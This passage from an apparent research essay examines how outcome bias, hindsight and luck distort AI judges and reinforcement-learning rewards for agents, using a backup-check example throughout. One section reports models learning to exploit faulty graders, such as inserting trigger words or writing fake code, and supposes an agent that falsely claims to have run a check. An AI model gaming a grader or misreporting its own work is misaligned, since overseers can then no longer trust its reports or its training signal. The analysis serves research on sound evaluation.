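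Results are most directly useful for learning about the environment. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Each draw is evidence about the proportion of red cards if that proportion is unknown, but not if the deck is an ordinary one and each card is replaced. In the original backup case, the odds are known, so another loss adds no information about them. Real documentation can be out of date, so a loss in a real run may be evidence that the documented odds are wrong.

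Suppose the agent and the company are both 95% confident that the status report misses one incomplete backup in ten, as documented, and think there is a 5% chance that it now misses half. The agent reads "complete" and must decide whether to run the restore test. The table is again worth $100,000, but the delay would now cost $3,500. Across both possibilities, the risk of loss is about 2.9%, so the test is worth about $2,900. The agent reasonably goes ahead without the test and loses the table.

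The loss raises the chance that the documentation is wrong from 5% to about 21%. The next time the report shows "complete", the risk of a loss will be about 4.4% and the restore test will be worth about $4,400, more than the delay costs. The company should now add the test to its procedure, although the agent was right to skip it.

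## Do AI graders judge the same decision differently when the outcome changes?

The first evidence suggested that outcomes sway AI judges more than they sway people, even though an AI judge can apply the same instructions to every run and has no professional reputation to defend. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychological experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. One tested how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki, the effects were much larger in the models than in people.

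Part of the difference may come from how uniform the models' answers were. Almeida and colleagues found that models tended to exaggerate human effects, partly because their answers varied less. Cohen's d divides the difference between average ratings by the standard deviation, so a bad ending that lowers the average rating by one point gives a d of 0.67 when the standard deviation is 1.5, but 4 when it is 0.25. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time can therefore produce a huge d even if the outcome shifts its ratings only slightly.

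All four models were replaced long ago, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. A test of outcome bias in current models has to keep the decision and everything known about it the same, and change only an outcome that adds no information about the decision.

### Lessons from a chance failure

Nakayashiki came closest to such a test in an experiment run in October 2026. The experiment used 256 invented settings. Each had a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same, one better than the other. Each also included a log of both tools' last 180 to 365 runs.

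A model read the transcript of a scripted previous run and wrote a lesson for future runs. The instructions for writing the lesson came almost word for word from ReasoningBank, a system that lets agents store lessons from past runs and has separate instructions for successful and failed runs. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting 90,084 answers from eleven models.

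When the agent in the previous run had sensibly used the better tool, the models then chose the worse tool at these rates:

| Note in memory | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant fact** | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Lesson written from the success** | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Lesson written from the failure** | 0.2% | 11.6% |

The models chose the worse tool mainly when they had both learned that the better one had just failed and read a lesson drawn from that failure. When they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, ten of the eleven models never chose the worse tool after the failure. The lesson also did little harm when the models read it after a success.

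Nakayashiki's main measure is how much more the previous run's result affected the rate of wrong choices with a matching lesson than with an irrelevant note. The difference is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points. The tools' success rates differed by 15 to 43 points, so the extra wrong choices would lower the next run's success rate by about 1.7 to 4.8 points. This is a modest loss for one run, but it could recur over many runs if an agent keeps reading the stored lesson.

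In half of the settings, the models read in the log that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those settings and 18.1 in the others. The 4.2 points are the best evidence of outcome bias here, because the models could infer nothing about the next run from the failure. In the other settings, a model had some reason to suspect a current fault, but it already knew about the failure, so the lesson added no new observation. The model may have assumed that the lesson reflected wider experience, since it knew only that its notes came from earlier runs.

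Even the 4.2 points measure a later choice, not a grade. The model that wrote the lesson had to interpret the run, but nobody asked it to rate the decision. Some of the mistakes may also have little to do with how it judged the decision. In one setting, the better of two backup tools had failed, and Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson recommending the other tool if the better one failed during a run. The advice was sensible for that situation, but in the next session the same model followed it at the start of a new run, before anything had failed, while noting that failures were independent. Nakayashiki did not measure how often this happened.

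By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after one chance failure that the choice of tool had been sound and that about one run in eight could be expected to fail. It advised future sessions to keep using the more reliable tool.

### Why lucky successes did less

When the scripted agent had used the worse tool and succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no effect. Models chose the worse tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The effect was 0.2 points on the main measure, and the analysis ruled out one as large as 10 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception. It chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 settings with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

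Nakayashiki suggests that the writing instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the model has to reflect on why the run failed and propose ways to prevent it, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. After a success, the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

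If the instructions are responsible, the same could happen in grading. A judge that has to explain why a run failed may find fault even with an agent that checked the backup and was unlucky. Asking whether the agent chose well, given what it knew, allows the judge to answer that the agent made no mistake.

### Two changes to the instructions

Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the writing instructions. One added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the response that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

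| Model | ReasoningBank's instructions | With the note on decision quality | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 Max** | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| **Mistral Large 4** | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| **Kimi K3** | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
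| **GPT-6 Luna** | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average of all 11** | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The note eliminated the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash but had no effect on Mistral Large 4. By a rule fixed in advance, the note reduced harm in three of the six most affected models, and the single instruction reduced it in five. The single instruction differs from the original in its neutral wording and its option to change nothing, and it isn't clear which helped more.

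Every failure in the experiment was a temporary error, and the better tool always remained better, so a change that made models ignore all failures would have scored perfectly. The two changes still need testing on cases where a failure means the tool has broken.

The results varied widely between models. Three models never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in more than a third of cases. Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so these figures don't show whether the strongest models write better lessons or are better at ignoring bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures but was never misled. Grok 4.7 didn't mention it in any of its lessons, yet chose it in 10.5% of cases. Screening stored lessons for the worse tool's name would therefore have flagged harmless lessons from Claude Opus 5.5 and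 missed the harmful ones from Grok 4.7.

A model that ignores a bad instruction may still be misled by a bad lesson. In one condition, the memory note told the model to use the worse tool first and gave no reason. Kimi K3 never followed this note in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, but lessons drawn from chance failures misled both models.

### Judging an earlier moment with later information

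The models in this experiment had a log of each tool's reliability, but someone grading a real run usually has to work out what the agent could have known at each step. Several medical studies from 2026 bear on whether language models can do this. In *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning*, Matsuura and colleagues gave models complete timelines of patients' care. According to Nakayashiki's summary, the models' judgments shifted in a way that suggests hindsight bias.

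*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 96 real admissions to a cardiology ward. At each stage of a stay, five models had to decide on a likely diagnosis, tests and treatment. In one condition, the models saw only the results available by then. In the other, they saw the results of the whole stay but still had to decide as of that stage.

When models had the whole record, they explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet in 51.2% of decisions before the final stage, with a range of 21.6% to 83.9% across models. An AI judge identified these cases, but counting the decisions that cited the code of a later result gave almost the same figure, 52.8%. On admission, Gemma 3 27B ordered fewer immediate tests and recommended more treatments when it had the later results than when it didn't.

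Chen and colleagues then scored these decisions in two ways. When the models saw the whole record, 90.9% of their decisions named the diagnosis that doctors eventually documented, compared with 87.4% when they saw results as they arrived. But the AI judge considered only 41.9% of the whole-record decisions defensible on what was known at the time, compared with 69.7% of those made as results arrived. A grader who checked decisions against the final diagnosis would therefore prefer the whole-record decisions, even though the judge found fewer of them defensible.

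The prompt gave the time of the decision but also included the later results, so the models may have treated those results as permissible evidence. This experiment doesn't show whether a clearer instruction to disregard them would have worked.

The AI judge that rated the decisions for safety also knew each patient's final diagnosis. Chen and colleagues gave it four rules against hindsight, one of which was not to penalise a model for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. Across all the cases, which included two further sets, the judge still rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe when the models saw results as they arrived, while physicians put the figure at 23.5%. The physicians knew the diagnosis too, so that knowledge alone can't explain why the judge was harsher. Measuring how knowing the diagnosis affected the judge would require running it on the same decisions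 without the diagnosis.

Later information also makes it easier to see what an agent should have looked for. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had GPT-5.5 diagnose 181 cases by requesting one piece of evidence at a time. It also read each complete case, without the reference diagnosis, and picked out the most useful evidence. It could give the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases after three requests, and in 73.5% with the first three items it had picked from the complete cases.

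Some of the requests had produced nothing new. But when Ling limited the hindsight selection to the same number of facts, it still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases, while the model reached only 52.5% even with twelve requests. A model acting as a grader could therefore name the test an agent should have ordered, even though it would often have failed to order that test itself. Ling did not ask the model to grade anyone, so the result doesn't show that it would grade unfairly.

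Hiding the final result may not be enough if the person who wrote the record knew it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) examined tests for diagnostic agents that draw their cases from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Four small open models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 patients. They were right in 25.4% of cases with a reconstruction of the information available when the patient arrived, 39.7% with a summary like those used in the benchmarks, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

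Removing the names of diagnoses lowered the scores but left the gaps almost unchanged. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut), still pointed to the answer. Benchmark builders had worried more about another source of hindsight, the simulators that generate results for tests the patient never had. These simulators often have access to the diagnosis, but Zhu and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to how strongly the simulated laboratory results pointed to it.

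Some of the gap between the texts is legitimate, because a doctor at the bedside would have heard things that the arrival records leave out. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the whole gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The same problem could affect an AI judge that reads a summary of an agent's run. If an engineer wrote the summary after a data loss, the choice of details may reveal the loss even if the summary never mentions it.

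These medical experiments all vary how much information a model has about a case while the outcome stays the same. They show that later information is hard to keep out, which makes hindsight bias in AI graders more plausible, but they can't show whether a grader would rate the same decision differently if it had turned out well.

### Judges that defer to a verdict

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges that could gather their own evidence by running code, querying databases and opening files. Each judge first decided whether an agent had completed its task. It then judged the same run again with one false sentence added to its instructions, stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

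In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed both times that all 200 had arrived, but it passed the run without the false note and failed it with the note.

Across five sets of tasks, the note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Brown and colleagues found that in 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These judges reversed themselves more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run changed about one correct verdict in ten.

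False reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success on four of the five sets of tasks. This resembles the difference between chance failures and lucky successes in Nakayashiki's experiment, though the causes may differ.

Brown and colleagues kept the run the same, as a test of outcome bias should, but they changed what an expert had supposedly concluded rather than what actually happened. Their judges also decided whether the task was complete, which is a question of fact, rather than whether the agent had chosen well. A judge that can be swayed on a fact it has just checked is probably at least as easy to sway on a matter of judgment, but this is a guess. The result is already a practical reason to keep earlier verdicts out of a judge's instructions.

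### Comparing matched runs

None of these experiments has a current AI judge score the same agent decision after both a good and a bad result. Liu and colleagues' comparison of AI judges, described earlier, comes close in one respect, because the judges scored the same action with and without seeing the later steps, but all of those runs had succeeded.

A direct test would need transcripts that differ only in the outcome. Suppose a judge reads 100 transcripts in which an agent checked the backup, read "complete" and lost the data, and it calls the decision careless in 40 of them. That rate alone doesn't show outcome bias, because the judge might call the decision careless just as often in matching transcripts where the data survived.

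Mohammadi's support-desk runs show how misleading a figure can be without this comparison. Four of the six kinds of planted fault left the agent's final reply exactly as it was, so the judge that saw only the request and the reply could not have detected them. It nevertheless flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind, and the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

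paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

which was zero for this judge. The same model, when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one, flagged all the faults of these four kinds and none of 100 clean runs. Its paired discrimination was 1, the highest possible value.

Mohammadi changed the agent's actions to find out whether judges notice mistakes. A test of outcome bias would keep the actions the same and change only the result:

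outcome effect = average score after a good result − average score after a bad result

In the backup case, the judge would read the documented odds and one transcript at a time, so any reliable difference in scores would be outcome bias. Brown and colleagues had each judge assess every run three times and took the majority verdict, which helps separate a real effect from random variation in the judge's answers.

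A judge can show no outcome effect and still be unable to tell good decisions from bad ones. One small model in Mohammadi's experiment flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. A judge that flags every run would show no outcome bias. The test therefore also has to include agents that skip the check, to test whether the judge scores worse decisions lower. Nakayashiki's scripted runs already combine good and bad decisions with good and bad results. A developer could use them for this by asking a judge to score each decision instead of writing a lesson from it.

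## What do outcome-based rewards do with luck?

Developers often train agents only on the result of a run. In the backup case, an outcome-based reward might be 1 if the customer records survive and 0 if they are lost. This gives 0 to the 2% of careful runs that lose data by chance, and 1 to the 80% of careless runs in which the records survive anyway. These scores are a poor way to judge single decisions, but training on them can still teach an agent to check, because checking earns more reward on average over many runs.

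### Why luck can average out

Policy-gradient methods train an agent by making its actions more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this is crude because these methods credit an action with everything that happens after it.

Let π(a|h) be the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. For each action in a run, the algorithm changes the agent's parameters by an amount proportional to

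R × ∇ log π(a|h)

Here R is the reward for the run, and ∇ log π(a|h) is the direction of change that makes a more likely after h. Now split the reward into two parts:

R = E[R | h,a] + luck

The first part is the average reward over all runs in which the agent takes a after h. Luck is the difference between this run's reward and that average, so it averages zero across those runs. The direction ∇ log π(a|h) depends only on h and a, so it is the same in all of them. Luck multiplied by the direction therefore also averages zero, and the average update contains only E[R | h,a].

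That is decision quality as defined earlier, with the reward as the value of the result. Missing rows in one backup affect the reward for that run, but over many runs they affect the average reward only in proportion to how often they occur after that history. Those odds come from the training environment, so if backups fail more often there than in the company's real systems, the agent will learn to be too cautious.

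Suppose an agent checks the backup with probability p, currently 0.5. Its average reward is 0.80 + 0.18p, so the correct update raises p with a strength of 0.18. The table shows what single runs contribute to the update, first with the plain reward and then after subtracting a baseline of 0.89, the agent's current average reward. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount.

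| Run | Share of runs | Update to p, plain reward | Update to p, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks, data survive** | 49% | +2 | +0.22 |
| **Checks, data lost** | 1% | 0 | −1.78 |
| **Skips, data survive** | 40% | −2 | −0.22 |
| **Skips, data lost** | 10% | 0 | +1.78 |
| **Average** | | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| **Standard deviation** | | 1.88 | 0.60 |

With the baseline, a chance loss after a check pushes the agent away from checking eight times as hard as a success pushes it towards checking. The average push is still towards checking, because losses are ten times as common after a skipped check. Lewis's penalty lottery also gave equal expected penalties to people who took equal risks, but each of his criminals drew only once, while an agent in training draws thousands of times.

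### Too few runs, and disasters too rare to see

The standard deviations in the table show how much training relies on averaging over many runs. It takes about 44 runs with the baseline, and about 435 with the plain reward, before the average update is twice its standard error. With eight runs and a baseline, the standard error is 0.21, which is larger than the average update of 0.18.

This example has one decision and a large difference between the options. A real run may contain hundreds of actions, most of which hardly affect the result, and each receives credit or blame for all the luck in the run.

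Luck is a bigger problem when disasters are rare. Suppose skipping some precaution saves a little time but destroys the table in one run in 10,000. If the agent skips it in 9,600 training runs, there is a 38% chance of no disaster, in which case the agent learns only that skipping is faster. The average reward for skipping would be correct if the whole training process were repeated many times, but the developer trains the agent only once.

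The same difficulty affects measurement. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that runs of language-model agents seldom reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes, and that each run takes several model calls. Its method runs a small pilot study, estimates which steps most affect the average result in the worst fraction of runs, and uses most of the remaining budget to test those steps. A developer who wants to know what happens when a status report is wrong would do well to stage a wrong report instead of waiting for one.

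### Training only on the runs that succeeded

A popular shortcut is to throw away the failed runs and train the agent to imitate the rest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what this does. If V(h) is the agent's overall success rate after history h, and Q(h,a) its success rate when it takes action a there, the new probability of a is

π(a|h) × Q(h,a) / V(h)

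In the backup case, the agent's probability of checking rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.98 / 0.89, or about 55%. The update still favors checking despite the lucky successes, because careful runs pass the filter slightly more often than careless ones. Russo proves that the exact version of this update never lowers the success rate.

But it can be very slow. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and an agent that starts by choosing each equally often closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy in one round. The filter also discards the failed runs, which are much stronger evidence than the successful ones about whether an agent checked.

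*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, repeating the update converges to the best policy available among the actions the agent took at the start. In the backup case, 23 exact rounds would raise the probability of checking from 50% to 99%. But if the original agent never tried a restore test, imitating its successes will not introduce one.

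Successful runs also come disproportionately from easy circumstances. Russo warns that selecting them favors "lucky draws" from the environment along with good actions, and an agent that imitates the actions can't re-create the luck. For the agent that checks half the time, 90% of the successful runs had a complete backup, compared with 80% of all runs. The training data therefore make the job look safer than it is.

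Training on successful runs can fail outright when the developer raises the threshold for success. Suppose the reward deducts 0.01 for the second that a check takes, and the developer keeps only runs that scored above 0.995. Every run that includes the check now scores too low, so the data consist entirely of runs that skipped the check and succeeded anyway. After one round of exact imitation, the agent never checks, and its success rate drops from 89% to 80%. This is consistent with Russo's analysis, in which a threshold can speed up improvement but may also train for something other than the real objective. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) had already found that related methods, which label each past run with the result it reached, don't necessarily improve the agent.

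### Scoring runs against each other

Most current training of this kind for language models uses some form of group-relative scoring. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the best-known method. The agent attempts the same prompt several times, often eight, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. The group average replaces a separately trained estimate of how well the agent ought to do. Many versions then divide by the group's standard deviation:

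score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Without the division, the scores in a group always add up to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this makes the scores of any two runs in a group negatively correlated, so one run's bad luck raises the others' scores. If eight agents all check the backup and one loses its data by chance, the unlucky run scores −0.875 and the other seven score +0.125 each.

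If all eight took exactly the same action after the same history, these pushes cancel and the probability of checking doesn't change. The noise affects whatever happened to differ between the runs, such as the order in which the agents read two files or how they phrased a query. The unlucky agent's incidental habits become less likely even though they didn't cause its low reward.

Groups in which every run gets the same reward produce no update. In the backup case, an agent with an 89% success rate succeeds in all eight runs 39% of the time. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that in the remaining groups the average reward, which serves as the baseline, is too low on easy tasks and too high on hard ones. For this agent, those groups have an average success rate of 82%, so the algorithm treats the task as harder than it is. As a result, failures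 on easy tasks get too small a penalty and successes on hard tasks get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error. Yang and colleagues note that the error concerns only groups with mixed results, and that the baseline is unbiased over all groups.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do more serious damage when results differ in size. Suppose agents that check always keep the data and receive a reward of 0.99. In 999 runs out of 1,000, agents that skip the check receive 1, but in the other run they lose the table and receive −100. Checking is clearly better, with an average reward of 0.99 against about 0.90. But in a group of eight with four runs of each kind and no loss, the standard deviation is so small that dividing by it turns the 0.01 advantage into scores of about +0.93 for skipping and −0.93 for checking. In the rare group where a run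 loses the table, that run scores about −2.47, the lowest score possible in a group of eight, however bad the result. On average, training strongly reinforces skipping, and more runs would only make it do so more reliably. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

### How much of the reward is luck?

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured the problem in a tool-using agent, the two-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-2B. The agent changed addresses, issued refunds and arranged shipments in a simulated back office where tools failed at random. At the training fault rate of 25% of eligible calls, about three quarters of runs had at least one fault.

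Sakib calls the full set of chance events in a run its schedule, and splits the variance in reward into two parts:

- σ²(env) is the variance between schedules, after averaging the reward over many runs on each schedule.
- σ²(pol) is the average variance between runs that face the same schedule.

The luck share is the environment's part of the total:

λ = σ²(env) / (σ²(env) + σ²(pol))

In the backup case, the schedule specifies whether tonight's backup is complete and whether the status report would miss an incomplete one. An agent that checks the report half the time always succeeds if the backup is complete. If the backup is incomplete, the agent succeeds half the time when the report would show this and always fails when the report would miss it. σ²(env) is therefore about 0.053 and σ²(pol) about 0.045, so the luck share is 54%.

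The remaining 46% includes the agent's random choice of whether to check and the interaction between that choice and the state of the backup, so it isn't purely skill. Sakib makes the same reservation, because whether an agent survives a given fault may depend on what it does next.

Sakib estimated the share by having the agent attempt each of 16 tasks under eight schedules, eight times per schedule. Across the six runs that trained with tool faults, the luck share was 33% to 38% at the start and 44% to 53% after 100 training steps. It probably rose because the agent became more consistent, so less of the variation came from the agent itself. If the backup agent always checked, every difference in its results would be due to luck and the share would be 100%.

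These figures describe one simulator, which Sakib adjusted until luck mattered. An earlier version had a luck share of only 0.03. The luck share in real environments could fall between those of the two versions or be higher than both.

Errors by the grader are another source of luck. In a separate condition, Sakib's grader recorded 10% of correct results as failures at random. Take eight runs that are all correct, and suppose the grader wrongly fails one. After the division by the standard deviation, that run scores −2.47 and the others +0.35 each, although nothing distinguishes them. At this error rate, the chance that an all-correct group shows some false difference is

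1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸ ≈ 57%

Sakib counted 2,080 such groups out of 3,726 in training, or 56%. Even a 2% error rate would produce false differences in 15% of all-correct groups. A group of eight agents that all check the backup would also have a 15% chance of at least one loss through bad luck.

### Giving the whole group the same luck

Sakib's remedy is to give all runs in a group the same schedule of faults. If the third attempt to reach a certain customer record fails in one run, it fails in every run that makes a third attempt. Tying each fault to an event instead of a position in the run keeps the schedules aligned when agents act in different orders. Each new group gets a new schedule, so over all of training each run faces the same odds as before.

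The backup case shows why this might help. With separate luck, as calculated earlier, a run with a check beats one without it in 19.6% of pairs and loses in 1.6%. If both runs face the same backup and the same status report, the run with the check wins in 18% of pairs and never loses. Sharing the luck removes the misleading comparisons and keeps the gap between wins and losses at 18 points.

More generally, sharing removes σ²(env) from the difference between two runs' rewards, which lowers the variance of that difference by the luck share. Sakib also proves that the average policy gradient stays correct if each run's baseline is the average reward of the other runs. Including the run itself in the baseline only makes the update smaller, by one eighth in a group of eight. The proof doesn't cover scores divided by the standard deviation.

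Sakib trained agents with shared and separate schedules, using three random seeds for each. Sakib registered the criteria for success in advance, but disclosed that one of the 14 training runs had already finished by then.

| Result | Shared schedules | Separate schedules | Registered criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool faults: final success under faults** | 66.8% | 61.8% | Secondary |
| **Tool faults: average success during training** | 0.629 | 0.592 | Missed, because one seed showed no gain |
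| **Grader errors: average success during training** | 0.864 | 0.862 | Missed |

The final gain under tool faults was 5.1 points before rounding. It was positive for all three seeds but ranged from 1.0 to 10.2 points. However, both main criteria for learning failed. When Sakib repeated one of the training runs on different hardware, its average success changed by 0.05, more than the effect of sharing in either condition, so three seeds are too few to settle much.

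Sharing schedules also produces more groups in which every run gets the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them. Under tool faults, this happened in just over half of the groups with shared schedules, compared with about 13% of the groups with separate schedules. If a shared fault makes the task impossible, all eight runs fail and the agent learns nothing from any of them.

A less noisy comparison doesn't guarantee a less noisy update either. Sakib gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses once between a right and a wrong action, in groups of eight runs, with a 10% chance that the grader fails a correct answer. When the whole group shares the grader's error, the variance of reward differences falls by 9%, but the variance of the policy gradient more than doubles. This is because a shared error removes a group's entire signal in one group out of ten, while separate errors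 remove only part of it, and when the signal is strong, sharing the error adds more variation than it removes. In Sakib's actual agent the variance did fall, by 21% to 30% under grader errors and by 40% to 63% under tool faults, so the counterexample isn't typical of that setting, but a developer would have to measure the effect in each new setting.

### Grading errors that do not average out

Random grading errors shrink the signal without changing its direction, up to a point. Suppose a grader passes a fraction f₊ of failed runs and rejects a fraction f₋ of successful ones, whatever else is true of the run. The recorded difference between two actions is then the true difference multiplied by

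J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

If the grader rejects 10% of successes in the backup case, the advantage of checking falls from 0.18 to 0.162. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that such errors mainly slow learning as long as J, the share of successes the grader accepts minus the share of failures it accepts, is above zero. If J is zero, the agent learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes it fail more often.

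In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and found that this roughly holds, with exceptions. One model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the grader had reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. Errors that affected a whole group were less harmful than errors that affected single runs. In one study, reversing up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual runs lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This fits Sakib's reasoning about false differences within a group.

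A systematic error, which depends on what the agent does, affects training differently from a random one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals and planted faults in the grader in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. One grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to begin with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but they stopped improving too early. Another grader accepted any answer that contained "python". The models began writing code they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report success rates of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for a correct grader.

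The grader's overall error rate at the start of training does not predict how much harm its errors will do. An error that the grader rarely makes at first can ruin training once the model learns to trigger it, because the model then does so in nearly every run. Wrongly rejecting good answers in a particular format did much less harm, since the models switched to another format.

An agent could exploit a grader of the backup case in the same way. If the grader reads only the closing message, an agent that skips the check but claims to have made it gets full credit, so training would reinforce making the claim whether or not the agent did the check.

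A grader that merely takes off points after a loss shows outcome bias in each case, but over many runs its deductions still push in the right direction. Hindsight errors are mainly dangerous when they become rules.

In the earlier example, the agent that has read "complete" is right to skip the restore test, because the delay would cost $10,000 and the test is worth only about $2,440. But an engineer who writes the rubric the morning after a loss might feel that the risk to the $100,000 table was closer to 25% than 2.4%, and have the grader penalize every agent $25,000 for omitting the test. Because lucky and unlucky runs get the same penalty, averaging over many runs doesn't remove the error. With enough training, the agent will reliably shut the shop for an hour to run the test before every migration. A reward based on actual losses and delays would have taught it the right choice, even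 though that reward would be very unfair to the agent in the occasional run that lost the table.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Subtracting the luck from the score

An evaluator can remove much of the luck directly when the odds of chance events are known. Poker researchers have done this for years, because the luck of the cards hides differences in skill even over very long matches. In one 80,000-hand match, professionals beat the program Claudico by a margin that players consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

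Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced the method that has since become standard. After each chance event, such as the deal of a card, it adds a correction to the player's score:

correction = estimated value before the event − estimated value after it

The value before a card is dealt is the average of the estimates for every card that might come, weighted by probability. The correction therefore lowers a player's score after a good card and raises it after a bad one. It averages zero by construction, so it can't favour any player in the long run, even if the estimates are poor.

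Here is the same correction for an agent that checks the backup and has a 98% chance of keeping the data. In the "exact" columns, the evaluator assigns 1 to surviving data and 0 to lost data. In the "rough" columns, it assigns inaccurate values of 0.9 and 0.3, so the value before the event is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.888.

| | Raw score | Correction, exact | Corrected score, exact | Correction, rough | Corrected score, rough |
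|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data survive (98%)** | 1 | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.012 | 0.988 |
| **Data lost (2%)** | 0 | +0.98 | 0.98 | +0.588 | 0.588 |
| **Average** | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

A single run is enough to judge the quality of the decision when the estimates are exact. Rough estimates still reduce the unlucky agent's loss from 1 point to 0.4, and the average remains correct.

The full method also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, and averages over the hidden cards that player might have held. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it cut the standard deviation of the score per hand by 68%, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for a player's own choices makes sense when estimating how well the player does on average. A grader of one decision should leave that correction out, because it would remove the effect of the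 decision being graded.

Correcting for luck can reverse a verdict. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, recall that the poker program Pluribus lost money overall in an experiment against human professionals, but that its results after correction with AIVAT showed superhuman play. They also show that by adjusting the value estimates after seeing 10,000 hands from that experiment, they could make every player appear to have won by an absurd margin, and could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that the same player had both won and lost. AIVAT's guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the estimates before looking at the results.

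Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, apply similar reasoning to training. They treat the environment as a second player, called nature, and divide the return from a run into the average return, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of nature's moves. For the agent that checks the backup half the time, a run with a check and a chance loss breaks down as 0.89 + 0.09 − 0.98 = 0. A lucky run without a check breaks down as 0.89 − 0.09 + 0.20 = 1. If an algorithm could use only the middle term, the effect of the agent's actions, every run, lucky or not, would push the agent towards checking with the correct strength of 0.18. Pan and Schölkopf's algorithm has to learn all three terms from past runs, with a separate model of how the environment behaves, so errors in what it learns can leave some of the effect of luck in training.

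The odds are known for a deck of cards or a simulator whose developer set the fault rate, but the documented odds for a real backup service may be wrong. If the documentation lists a 1% risk of loss after a check and the true risk is 2%, the exact correction gives every run with a check a score of 0.99, whether or not the data survived. The corrected scores therefore hide the error, which would eventually show up in the uncorrected results.

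## Can training reuse past actions by their results without rewarding luck?

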